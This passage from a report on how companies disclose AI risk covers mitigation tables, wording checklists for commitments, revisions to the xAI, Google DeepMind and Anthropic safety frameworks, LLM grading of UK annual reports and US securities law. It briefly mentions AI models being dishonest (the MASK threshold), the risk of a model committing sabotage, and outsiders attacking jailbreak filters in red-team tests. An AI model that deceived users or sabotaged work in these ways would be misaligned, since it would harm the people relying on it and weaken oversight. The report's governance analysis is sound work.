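Since 32 of the 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk, at least three must have described a mitigation without acknowledging any risk.

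Without the link, a reader can't tell whether a mitigation is suitable. Suppose a bank writes that it "trains staff in responsible AI, keeps humans in the loop and monitors its models". Human review might help with unfair lending decisions, but it won't stop a criminal who uses a cloned voice to fool the human. A more useful disclosure from the same invented bank might look like this:

| Risk | Mitigation | Control threshold | Response if missed | Responsible |
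|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lending model treats some groups unfairly | Analysts compare decisions every month | Approval rates for applicants with similar finances differ by less than 2 percentage points | Staff take over lending decisions within five days | Head of lending |
| Criminals use cloned voices to request transfers by phone | Customers confirm transfers above $5,000 in the bank's app | Testers succeed in fewer than 1 in 200 attempts | The bank suspends large phone transfers | Head of fraud prevention |
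| The chatbot gives customers false information about fees | Staff check 500 answers a week | Fewer than five answers are wrong | Staff answer all questions about fees | Head of customer service |
| Several AI agents trigger errors in one another | None yet | Not set | The bank keeps its agents separate until it has a plan, due in June | Chief risk officer |

A company could easily leave the last row out of a general statement about responsible AI. In the table, readers can see the gap and know when to ask about it again. The other rows let them dispute particular choices, such as whether five days is too long to leave an unfair lending model running.

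This table is a simplified public version of a risk register, a document companies use internally to track risks. Campos and colleagues recommend that each entry include the risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, the indicators and thresholds, and a plan with dates and resources. A company that keeps such a register could publish a shortened version with little extra work.

Current reporting schemes don't require companies to link mitigations to risks. Twenty-four organizations submitted reports in the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process framework, and reviewers found the answers too general and inconsistent to compare easily. The second version still has no question about which mitigation addresses which risk. Companies can get a common vocabulary from existing catalogues of controls, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which has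 72 subcategories of practices. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report against a catalogue of this kind and name the risk that each control addresses.

### Would more detail help attackers?

Some details would help criminals if published. The invented bank should probably have left the $5,000 threshold for extra checks out of its table, because a fraudster who knows it will ask for $4,900. Publishing an unfixed weakness is also dangerous. If the bank's testers had succeeded in one attempt in five, announcing that result too early could attract criminals.

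But most of the table would give attackers little help. A criminal learns almost nothing useful from the name of the person responsible for fraud, the frequency of the tests or the required success rate. Naming a strong encryption method also carries little risk, since good encryption is designed to stay secure when attackers know how it works. The need for secrecy justifies removing particular figures, which companies can mark as removed, but not replacing the whole table with a sentence about responsible AI.

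Precise promises also carry legal risk because they are easier to break. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. For a developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Repeated violations or private lawsuits could cost much more.

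A company can reduce this exposure without making its promise vague. For example, it could commit to either suspending a system within five days or publishing its reasons for not doing so. This leaves room for unexpected circumstances, and outsiders can still check whether the company did one or the other.

Companies could also give sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as operators of critical infrastructure already do with cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities. But Saeri and colleagues found few equivalent channels for AI as of August 2026. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and frontier developers in California must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which keeps the reports private. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later.

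Other companies have to rely on rules written for different purposes. European financial companies must report major IT incidents, and a 2022 US law will require many large companies in 16 critical sectors to report cyber incidents once the government implements it. These rules would cover an AI failure that took down a payment system, but probably not a hiring tool that discriminated against applicants while running without interruption.

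Confidential reporting would suit the bank's $5,000 limit and its unfixed weaknesses. Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reporting should add to public disclosure instead of replacing it, because investors, researchers and the public can't compare companies using reports that only a regulator sees. The bank could still publish the risk, the required result, the person responsible and whether it met the threshold, and let the regulator check the figures it withheld.

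## Reading the wording of commitments and how it changes

In a draft safety framework from February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, the company had changed this to "we may notify". Readers can learn to spot hedges like "may" in a single sentence, and if they keep old versions, they can also see when the hedges appeared.

### A checklist for one sentence

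A promise that outsiders can predict, judge and check usually has seven parts. The list below is this report's own synthesis, not a published rubric.

| Part | Question for the reader | Wording that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who will do it? | "The appropriate team" |
| Action | What will they do? | "Prioritize", "work towards" |
| Trigger | What event sets it off? | "When necessary" |
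| Measure | What result counts as success? | "Robust", "acceptable" |
| Date | By when, or how often? | "Regularly" |
| Evidence | What can outsiders see afterwards? | "We keep internal records" |
| Consequence | What follows if the result is bad? | "We will take suitable steps" |

Some promises need fewer parts. A company that publishes its test results every March doesn't need a trigger, for example.

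Suppose the maker of a chatbot writes, "We are committed to robust safeguards against misuse." It could make the sentence operational by adding one part at a time:

| Part added | New wording | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "We will test the filters that block help with biological weapons" | A specific activity to ask about |
| Actor | "Our head of safeguards will hire outside testers to attack the filters" | Someone to hold responsible |
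| Trigger | "Before we release a new model" | An occasion on which to expect a test |
| Measure | "The filters pass if no more than 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed" | A limit that experts can dispute |
| Date | "Testing ends at least two weeks before the planned release" | A way to recognize a rushed test |
| Evidence | "We publish the testers' report within 30 days, whatever the result" | Results to compare with the limit |
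| Consequence | "If the filters fail, we delay the release until they pass a new test" | A prediction of what the company will do |

The finished promise still has loopholes. The company could call its next model an "update", or let thousands of employees use it for months before the release. Readers should therefore check how a company defines the terms that trigger its commitment, here "new model" and "release".

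A commitment can also use a precise measure that reveals little about the danger. In August 2025, xAI set a limit for misalignment under which it would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50%. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Outsiders can easily check whether xAI met this limit, but they learn little about the risk by doing so.

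Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a real example with most of the seven parts. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. In October, it announced that it had reached the goal early using an automated system, which it had compared with bounties run between April and September.

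Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap, including this one, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it grades its own progress. But this goal has a date, a comparison and a promised report, so outsiders can check it more fully than many statements that a company "will" do something.

### Wordings that undo a commitment

If a company says only that it "may" do something, it breaks no commitment by not doing it. Stelling and colleagues score "may" below "will" because one purpose of a framework is to specify a company's practices before a danger appears, while staff, regulators and the public can still examine them. A company that writes "may" hasn't settled on a practice for them to examine.

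Some phrases weaken a commitment in more than one way. Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company decides whether an update is necessary, and even then it doesn't commit to making one. "May" doesn't weaken a commitment when it gives a freedom to somebody else. For example, staff "may anonymously notify" an Anthropic executive of violations, but Anthropic has to maintain the process for doing so.

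Adjectives such as "severe" and "significant" make a commitment hard to interpret when the company doesn't define them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does better by defining a "significantly redacted" risk report as one that leaves out information readers of the public version would need to judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. Outsiders might still disagree with the decision, but they know what question Anthropic has to answer.

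Companies also promise to develop safeguards later. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" and Anthropic's promise to develop plans to audit its security program. A deferred safeguard can be part of a firm commitment if the company promises not to go past a certain point without it. Otherwise, it is only a research plan. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, for example, left the safeguards for its higher safety levels largely undefined, but the company committed to pausing if it reached a level without adequate ones.

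A deadline also lets outsiders check whether a company did what it said it would. In the draft it published on 20 February, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". The update is dated 20 August, three months late.

#### Risk measured against competitors

Some commitments depend on what other companies do. Google DeepMind compares dangerous capabilities with those of "widely available" models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards and its own contribution to the risk would be small.

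These clauses sound reasonable for one company at a time but can weaken standards across an industry. Suppose three developers each promise never to release a model more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If they take turns and each goes to the limit, the risk after ten releases is:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the starting level

All three companies have kept their promises, so an outsider who checked each one separately would find no violation, even though the public now faces more than twice the original risk from the newest model.

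Fixed thresholds also have a drawback. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that they could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. If the careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers, the public may be no safer.

Anthropic's version 3.0 partly addresses this problem. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. In the invented example, that acknowledgement would at least make the growing total visible.

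### How two frameworks became vaguer

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which the companies revised during the study. The examples below cover xAI's February and August 2025 versions and Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.0.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams test the safeguards | xAI "may also provide" outside red teams with unredacted versions of its publications |
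| xAI | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "will be updated through red-teaming" and revised threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | AI research "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
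| Google DeepMind | No provision for comparing risk with competitors' | A model's added risk relative to competitors can help justify deployment |

xAI changed more than individual verbs. In the August version, xAI (2025) introduced the whole document as an outline of thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. However, the draft was meant for "future models not currently in development", so it may never have applied to Grok 4.

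Google DeepMind's earlier wording was also imprecise. It joined the three councils with "and/or", so readers couldn't tell which one would make a given decision, and "e.g. 2x" was only an example of a substantial acceleration. But it gave readers much more to check than the later wording does, because they could ask about a named council or argue that research had doubled in speed.

The comparison lists only changes that lowered a score, so it doesn't show whether the companies improved other passages. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can also simplify its public document while strengthening what it does internally. They object mainly to unexplained changes, because outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something or retreated from a commitment.

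After the August document, xAI issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 31 December 2025 (xAI (2025)) and another version on 30 June 2026 (xAI (2026)). Both versions organize the company's testing around three kinds of model behavior: potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities that can be used for both good and harm.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

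Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0 (February 2026) and explained the change at length. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model now appears only among the recommendations.

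Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had already appeared.
- **Slow regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous levels, and in the United States they had turned towards competitiveness instead.
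- **Safeguards out of one company's reach.** RAND considers its highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The old promise was also weaker than many readers believed. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. According to GovAI, a footnote in the second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and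 that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. GovAI's reviewers also viewed the change negatively at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They later accepted it because they preferred honesty about constraints, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

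Version 3.0 keeps some duties to delay development. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can. But neither duty applies if Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

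The policy is therefore less operational than before about when Anthropic would stop, but more operational about what it will report, since it now promises a risk report every three to six months. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Outsiders could not have predicted this pause from the policy's wording. Outside the two cases above, version 3.4, the one in force, promises only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing".

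### The case for flexibility

Anthropic's first year with its policy is good evidence that early rules can be badly calibrated. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of cases where it had not fully met its own requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because staff wanted to improve them. It concluded that the deadline encouraged rushed work and extended it to six months. The policy had also required a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous capability, but nobody knew how to measure that margin with confidence.

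Another item on the list, however, was that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Those techniques were available, so an unrealistic rule didn't cause the lapse. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps more systematically. A company that cites its experience as a reason for flexibility should distinguish rules that didn't work from failures to follow workable rules.

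A company's need for flexibility is also a better reason to revise firm rules later than to write "may" at the outset. If a company commits to testing every three months and later changes the interval to six, outsiders can compare the two dated texts and ask what happened in between. A company that says only that it "may test periodically" can double the interval without anyone noticing.

A company could revise each firm rule just before the rule becomes inconvenient. Outsiders can guard against this only if they have a good record of the changes.

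### What a change log must contain

Few companies explain their revisions in a form that outsiders can use. METR added a section for a change log to its example framework in November 2025, and Anthropic has published one since 2024. To help an outsider tell learning from retreat, a log needs at least five things, which are again this report's own synthesis:

1. Every change of substance, with the old and new wording side by side.
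2. Whether each change asks more or less of the company.
3. The experience or evidence behind the change, in enough detail for someone to dispute it.
4. What the old rule would have required of the company's current and next models.
5. What replaces any protection that the company removed.

Anthropic's log is good on the third point and uneven on the others. Anthropic provides marked-up copies of versions 3.1 to 3.4, so readers can find every altered word. Its log for version 2.0 describes eleven of "the most notable changes" in prose but omits the wider exception for competitors, which affected the most important promise in the document. Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, and GovAI found no explanation in the new policy.

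Side-by-side wording would also make slow drift easier to see. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the progress of AI itself, not just the productivity of researchers. In version 3.4, it added that a model doesn't reach the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Both times, Anthropic chose the reading that a model would probably reach later, though it gave a plausible reason each time and the threshold is hard to define.

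A company has most reason to leave out the fourth item, what the old rule would have required. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic explained in the log that such thefts would add little to the risks in question. It didn't mention there that it was about to apply the standard for the first time, which it did that month.

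Something similar happened more openly in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under version 2.2, if a model could do that work, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had told readers that its models were close to the old threshold, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model anyway. Readers could connect the two events from their dates, but a good change log would have included the connection.

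## Grading annual reports by the thousand

Comparing two versions of one policy line by line can take hours, and stock exchanges list thousands of companies. To measure how often companies write anything specific about AI risk, researchers use language models to grade passages from annual reports. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did this for 9,821 reports that 1,362 UK listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026.

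Annual reports suit large-scale grading because companies must publish them and follow much the same structure. The UK's Financial Reporting Council also advises companies to describe risks specific to them instead of generic ones, although its guidance isn't mandatory.

### From keyword to grade

Each report goes through four steps:

1. Software searches for AI terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and extracts the text around each one, including two paragraphs before and two after. Broader terms such as "data analytics" don't count. This step produced 24,189 passages.
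2. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, labels what each passage is about: the company's own use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, harm that AI has already caused, or AI in general. A passage can have several labels. The model also discards false matches, such as "ML" for megalitres in a water company's report.
3. The model sorts each risk passage into one or more of ten categories, such as cybersecurity, regulation and workforce, and scores how directly the passage attributes the risk to AI.
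4. The model grades the passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive.

The attribution score exists because companies often mention AI and a danger together without connecting them. The model's instructions list "We use AI and face growing cyber threats" as a sentence to exclude because it doesn't present AI as the cause. Passages that make some connection score from 1 to 3.

| Score | Link between AI and the risk | Example from the instructions |
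|---|---|---|
| 3 | The text states that AI causes the risk | "AI-generated deepfakes are increasing fraud attempts against our clients" |
| 2 | The reader has to infer a little | "AI is increasing the possibility of data breaches and fraud" |
| 1 | The text only hints at a link | "The board created a new standard for AI and cybersecurity risk" |

The difference between a 3 and a 2 looks small, because the middle example also states fairly plainly that AI makes things worse. The difference between a 2 and a 1 matters more, because the sentence about the board names no danger but still counts as mentioning a cybersecurity risk. If only passages scoring 3 counted, the share of 2025 reports that mention an AI risk would fall from 41.2% to 30.3%.

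Jaworski and Sutton illustrate the three grades as follows:

| Grade | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Nothing that ties it to one company | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" |
| Moderate | A risk area, but no concrete response | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" |
| Substantive | A specific mechanism and a concrete response | The company has set aside £5 million to make three high-risk AI systems comply with the EU AI Act by the third quarter of 2025 |

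A substantive passage must explain both the risk and what the company does about it, and "we monitor" doesn't count as a response. Blackstone's clear account of how confidential information could leak through an AI application would get only a moderate grade unless the company also described its response.

In another respect the standard is lenient, because nobody outside the company has to be able to check the response. The instructions give the top grade to a company that audits all its models for bias, has its risk committee review the audits every quarter, and reports them to the board. An outsider would know to expect those audits but would never see their results. "Substantive" is therefore a lower standard than "operational", and some passages that meet it would reach only the "described process" rung of the ladder.

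### How one grade per report can hide good passages

To compare reports, Jaworski and Sutton give each one the most common grade among its risk passages. If two grades tie, the report gets the higher one.

Suppose a bank's report contains five passages on AI risk. In one, the bank explains that criminals clone customers' voices and that it hires testers to attack its phone line every month. In another, it explains that its lending model can misjudge unusual incomes and that staff review every decision above £50,000. In the other three, it names regulation, competition and dependence on suppliers as risks but describes no response. The report as a whole is graded moderate because three of its passages are moderate and only two are substantive.

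Now suppose the bank's lawyers water down the passage on competition until it is boilerplate. The report has become slightly worse, but its grade goes up:

| Risk passages in the report | Grade of the report |
|---|---|
| 2 substantive, 3 moderate | Moderate |
| 2 substantive, 2 moderate, 1 boilerplate | Substantive |
| 1 substantive and no others | Substantive |

The rule also favors short reports. A company that writes one good passage and stops gets the top grade, but it would lose that grade if it also listed two further risks without a response.

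This affects the study's best-known figure. 4.3% is the share of 2025 reports in which "substantive" was the most common grade, or tied for it, but the abstract describes it as the share that contain substantive disclosure of AI risk. The share with at least one substantive passage can't be lower and is probably higher. Jaworski and Sutton have published the graded passages, so anyone can count them differently.

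### What the British reports contain

| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI | Reports that mention an AI risk | Reports graded substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 28.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 36.8% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 55.2% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 65.5% | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Mentions of AI risk jumped most in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025, 643 reports mentioned an AI risk. Of these, 78.5% were moderate, 11.0% were boilerplate and 10.4% were substantive. The typical company names a real area of risk but says no more about it. Pure boilerplate is less common than critics of annual reports might expect.

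Jaworski and Sutton emphasize that the gap between the share of reports that mention an AI risk and the share graded substantive widened from 2.5 to 36.9 percentage points in five years. The gap grew mostly because more reports mentioned an AI risk. Since 2023, roughly a tenth of those reports have been graded substantive each year, so typical quality has hardly changed.

Companies are more forthcoming about what they do with AI. Among reports that describe the company's own use of AI, 33.8% were graded substantive. The comparison is rough because the standard for that grade is somewhat different (a named system and what it does), but that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

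The most commonly mentioned risks in 2025 were falling behind competitors (27.4% of reports), cybersecurity (25.7%) and technical failures (24.2%). Between 2020 and 2025, the number of reports mentioning workforce effects rose from three to 132, and the number mentioning misinformation, including deepfakes, rose from one to 162. On AIM, London's market for smaller companies, 6.4% of reports mentioned an AI risk, compared with 57.8% on the Main Market.

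Almost no company described harm that had already happened. The model flagged seven of the 9,821 reports for this, and when Jaworski and Sutton read the passages, only four described a real incident. They think this reflects where companies report incidents more than how often incidents occur. An annual report is therefore a poor place to look for a company's record of incidents, even if it describes the risks well.

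### How reliable are the grades?

To check the model, one person labeled 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The model found 97% of the 101 passages that dealt with a risk from AI. It flagged about 120 passages in all, and 82% of those were correct, which leaves about 22 false alarms. One false alarm is enough to move a report into the group that mentions an AI risk, so the 41.2% may be too high. But the keyword filter misses companies that write about "intelligent systems" without using an AI term, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

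The model and the person agreed much less on the kind of risk than on the type of mention, such as risk or supplier. Jaworski and Sutton measured the overlap by dividing the number of labels both had chosen by the number of different labels either had chosen. If the person chooses only cybersecurity and the model chooses cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, they share one label out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.33 for risk categories and 0.73 for types of mention.

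Jaworski and Sutton think much of the disagreement arose because the model added valid labels the person had missed. They may be right, but then the share of reports in each category depends on how readily the reader assigns labels. The ranking of categories is probably more reliable than the percentages, though the top three are so close that their order is uncertain too.

The test has three further weaknesses. After the first round, Jaworski and Sutton reviewed every disagreement between the person and the model and kept the labels they judged correct, which may have pulled the reference labels towards the model's answers. Only one person did the original labeling, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. All the test reports came from large companies in 2023 and 2024, so the figures for AIM and for early years come from using the method on kinds of reports it wasn't tested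 on.

The validation section gives no agreement figure for the three grades. Jaworski and Sutton call the line between moderate and substantive inherently subjective and the grades approximate. Because substantive reports are a small minority, the conclusion that most AI risk disclosure lacks detail would hold even with a fair amount of grading error. But the difference between 3.3% in 2024 and 4.3% in 2025 could easily come from how the model separates moderate from substantive.

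### The same pattern in American filings

US companies started writing about AI risk at about the same time. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings (10-Ks) from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The 2024 share is close to the British figure, but it counts every company that used an AI keyword in its risk factor section, even if the company didn't describe AI as a source of risk.

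Of the companies, 26% mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description, while only 7% did the reverse.

The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies by hand. The sample consisted of the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Legal risks took up the most space, averaging 11 sentences per filing, followed by competitive risks with eight. Risks to society, such as fraud, discrimination and unreliable systems, averaged five.

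The technology companies often attributed these societal risks to other people. Meta, for example, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how third parties use AI. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, these companies rarely acknowledged that how they build and release their own systems might contribute to the harm. Companies outside the technology sector were more likely to admit technical limitations. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, wrote that neither it nor the companies it invests in can fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs.

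This finding is based on ten companies, and the researchers don't count how many sentences blame someone else. Third parties do misuse AI, so a company that warns about them may just be accurate. Still, the finding exposes a gap in the British attribution score, because a passage can earn a 3 for explicitly blaming AI even if that AI belongs to someone else.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also describe boilerplate as common in all three groups, but they didn't measure it systematically, so their study can't show whether American companies are vaguer than British ones.

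### Older ways to measure vagueness

Accounting researchers were measuring the quality of risk factor disclosures long before companies wrote about AI. Some of the early work measured how much companies disclosed. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) reported that US companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, which suggests that these sections aren't just a formality, though a long section can still be vague.

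Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, proposed a simple measure of specificity. Software counts the names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divides the total by the number of words. Their example of a specific sentence is "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply". It contains two names in nine words, so its score is:

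2 / 9 ≈ 0.22

The vague version, in which one geographic segment relies on one supplier, scores zero.

To validate the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 95 risk factor sections. The students' ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.51 with the software's. The researchers also found that when a company's risk factors scored as more specific, its share price moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing, and financial analysts judged its risk more reliably. Investors apparently learn something from specific risk factors that they don't learn from general ones.

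To check this result, Hope and colleagues compared the specificity of risk factors filed in 2006 with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the rules required a risk factor section. They found no relationship, so the measure probably isn't just picking out companies whose shares always move a lot.

Counting names takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't distinguish a safeguard from a list of offices. "Our London, Paris and Tokyo teams use Microsoft's AI" has four names in nine words and describes no risk. Using a language model to check for a mechanism and a response can separate the two, but its judgments are harder to reproduce.

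Climate researchers came closer to measuring aspirational language. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on about two million paragraphs about climate, to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Their cheap talk index is the share of commitments that aren't specific:

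cheap talk index = non-specific commitments / all commitments

A company with ten commitments, seven of them vague, scores 0.7. Replacing a vague commitment with a specific one always improves the company's score on this index, but may not under the British rule for whole reports.

Bingler and colleagues also compared companies' scores on the index with their conduct. In the data for 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more than others did, but there was no clear link over the whole decade. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary standard for climate disclosure had, if anything, more cheap talk, while companies targeted by a coalition of investors had less. These are correlations, but they give some reason to think that vague commitments can be a warning sign. Repeating the test for AI would require an outcome as measurable as emissions.

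### What American law does to a warning

On paper, US law favors specific warnings. Suppose a software company forecasts $200 million in sales from a new AI product but sells only $50 million, and its shareholders sue. Under the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a judge can dismiss the claim early if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied the forecast. According to the congressional report on the law, boilerplate doesn't qualify. Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, has required a section on risk factors in annual filings. That section can itself supply the cautionary statements, as Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*.

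Specific wording seems to help companies in court less than the law suggests. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether a company's warnings were adequate. Judges were less likely to find warnings inadequate if they were longer and less specific.

One likely reason is that a vague warning covers more outcomes. If the software company had warned only about its chip supplier, the warning would have been little use when the product failed because customers disliked it. The most common reason judges gave for rejecting a company's warnings was that they left out an important risk. Some judges also took length as a sign of substance. One noted approvingly that Motorola's risk factors ran to more than eight pages. The sample includes only companies that shareholders had sued, so it can't show whether vague warnings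 prevent lawsuits.

The SEC's reviews may have a similar effect. The SEC was less likely to send a letter criticizing a company's risk factors if they resembled those of its industry peers. In a sample of 200 such letters, the SEC asked the company to add a risk factor in 57 and to remove one in only seven.

A company also faces legal trouble if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook, now Meta, warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. Shareholders sued, alleging that Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. A lower court dismissed these claims because the misuse was public knowledge by then, according to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit* (2023). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States,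 disagreed. It held in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023) that warning a risk "could" occur may be misleading if it already has. The court let this part of the case go ahead without deciding whether Facebook had committed fraud.

WLF (2025), an advocacy group that supported Facebook, argues that risk factors are about the future and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about the past. The Department of Justice sided with the shareholders, arguing that a risk factor can falsely imply that the event it warns of hasn't happened yet. The Department's view seems more persuasive, at least for AI. An investor who reads that a company's chatbot "could" leak customer records will assume that it hasn't, because otherwise the company would have said so. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal, so the ruling stands in the western states, while courts elsewhere take different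 approaches, as Kocinski (2025) explains in *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures*.

Automatic grading can't detect a warning that misleads by saying something could happen when it already has. If a company explained how its chatbot could leak records and described monthly tests to prevent it, the passage would count as substantive even if the chatbot had leaked thousands of records the year before. A reader has to check news reports and court records for past leaks.

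American disclosure rules may change. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports that in February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that companies could focus on distinctive risks if they no longer had to list "nearly every conceivable contingency" as a defense against lawsuits. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes one of his ideas, a shared list of common risks that companies could refer to instead of repeating. If general warnings about AI moved to such a list, the share of boilerplate in filings would fall even if no company became more specific.

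### Why are companies so vague about AI risk?

Jaworski and Sutton offer four explanations, more than one of which could be true.

Annual reports encourage hedged language about anything new, which may partly explain why so few are substantive on AI risk, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same reports describe the use of AI in detail about three times as often as its risks. Companies can also be specific about a risk they have dealt with for longer. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) classed 77.6% of the firms it covers as giving specific, verifiable climate disclosures, though it used a different method, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the tenth of reports mentioning AI risk that were substantive about it.

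Perhaps boards have little to describe yet because their companies are still working out how to manage AI. If so, disclosures should improve as procedures mature. The share has stayed at about a tenth since 2023, which appears to be weak evidence against this explanation. The number of reports that mention an AI risk more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, and newcomers with little to report could be keeping the share down even as companies that started earlier improve. Following the same companies from year to year would help test this.

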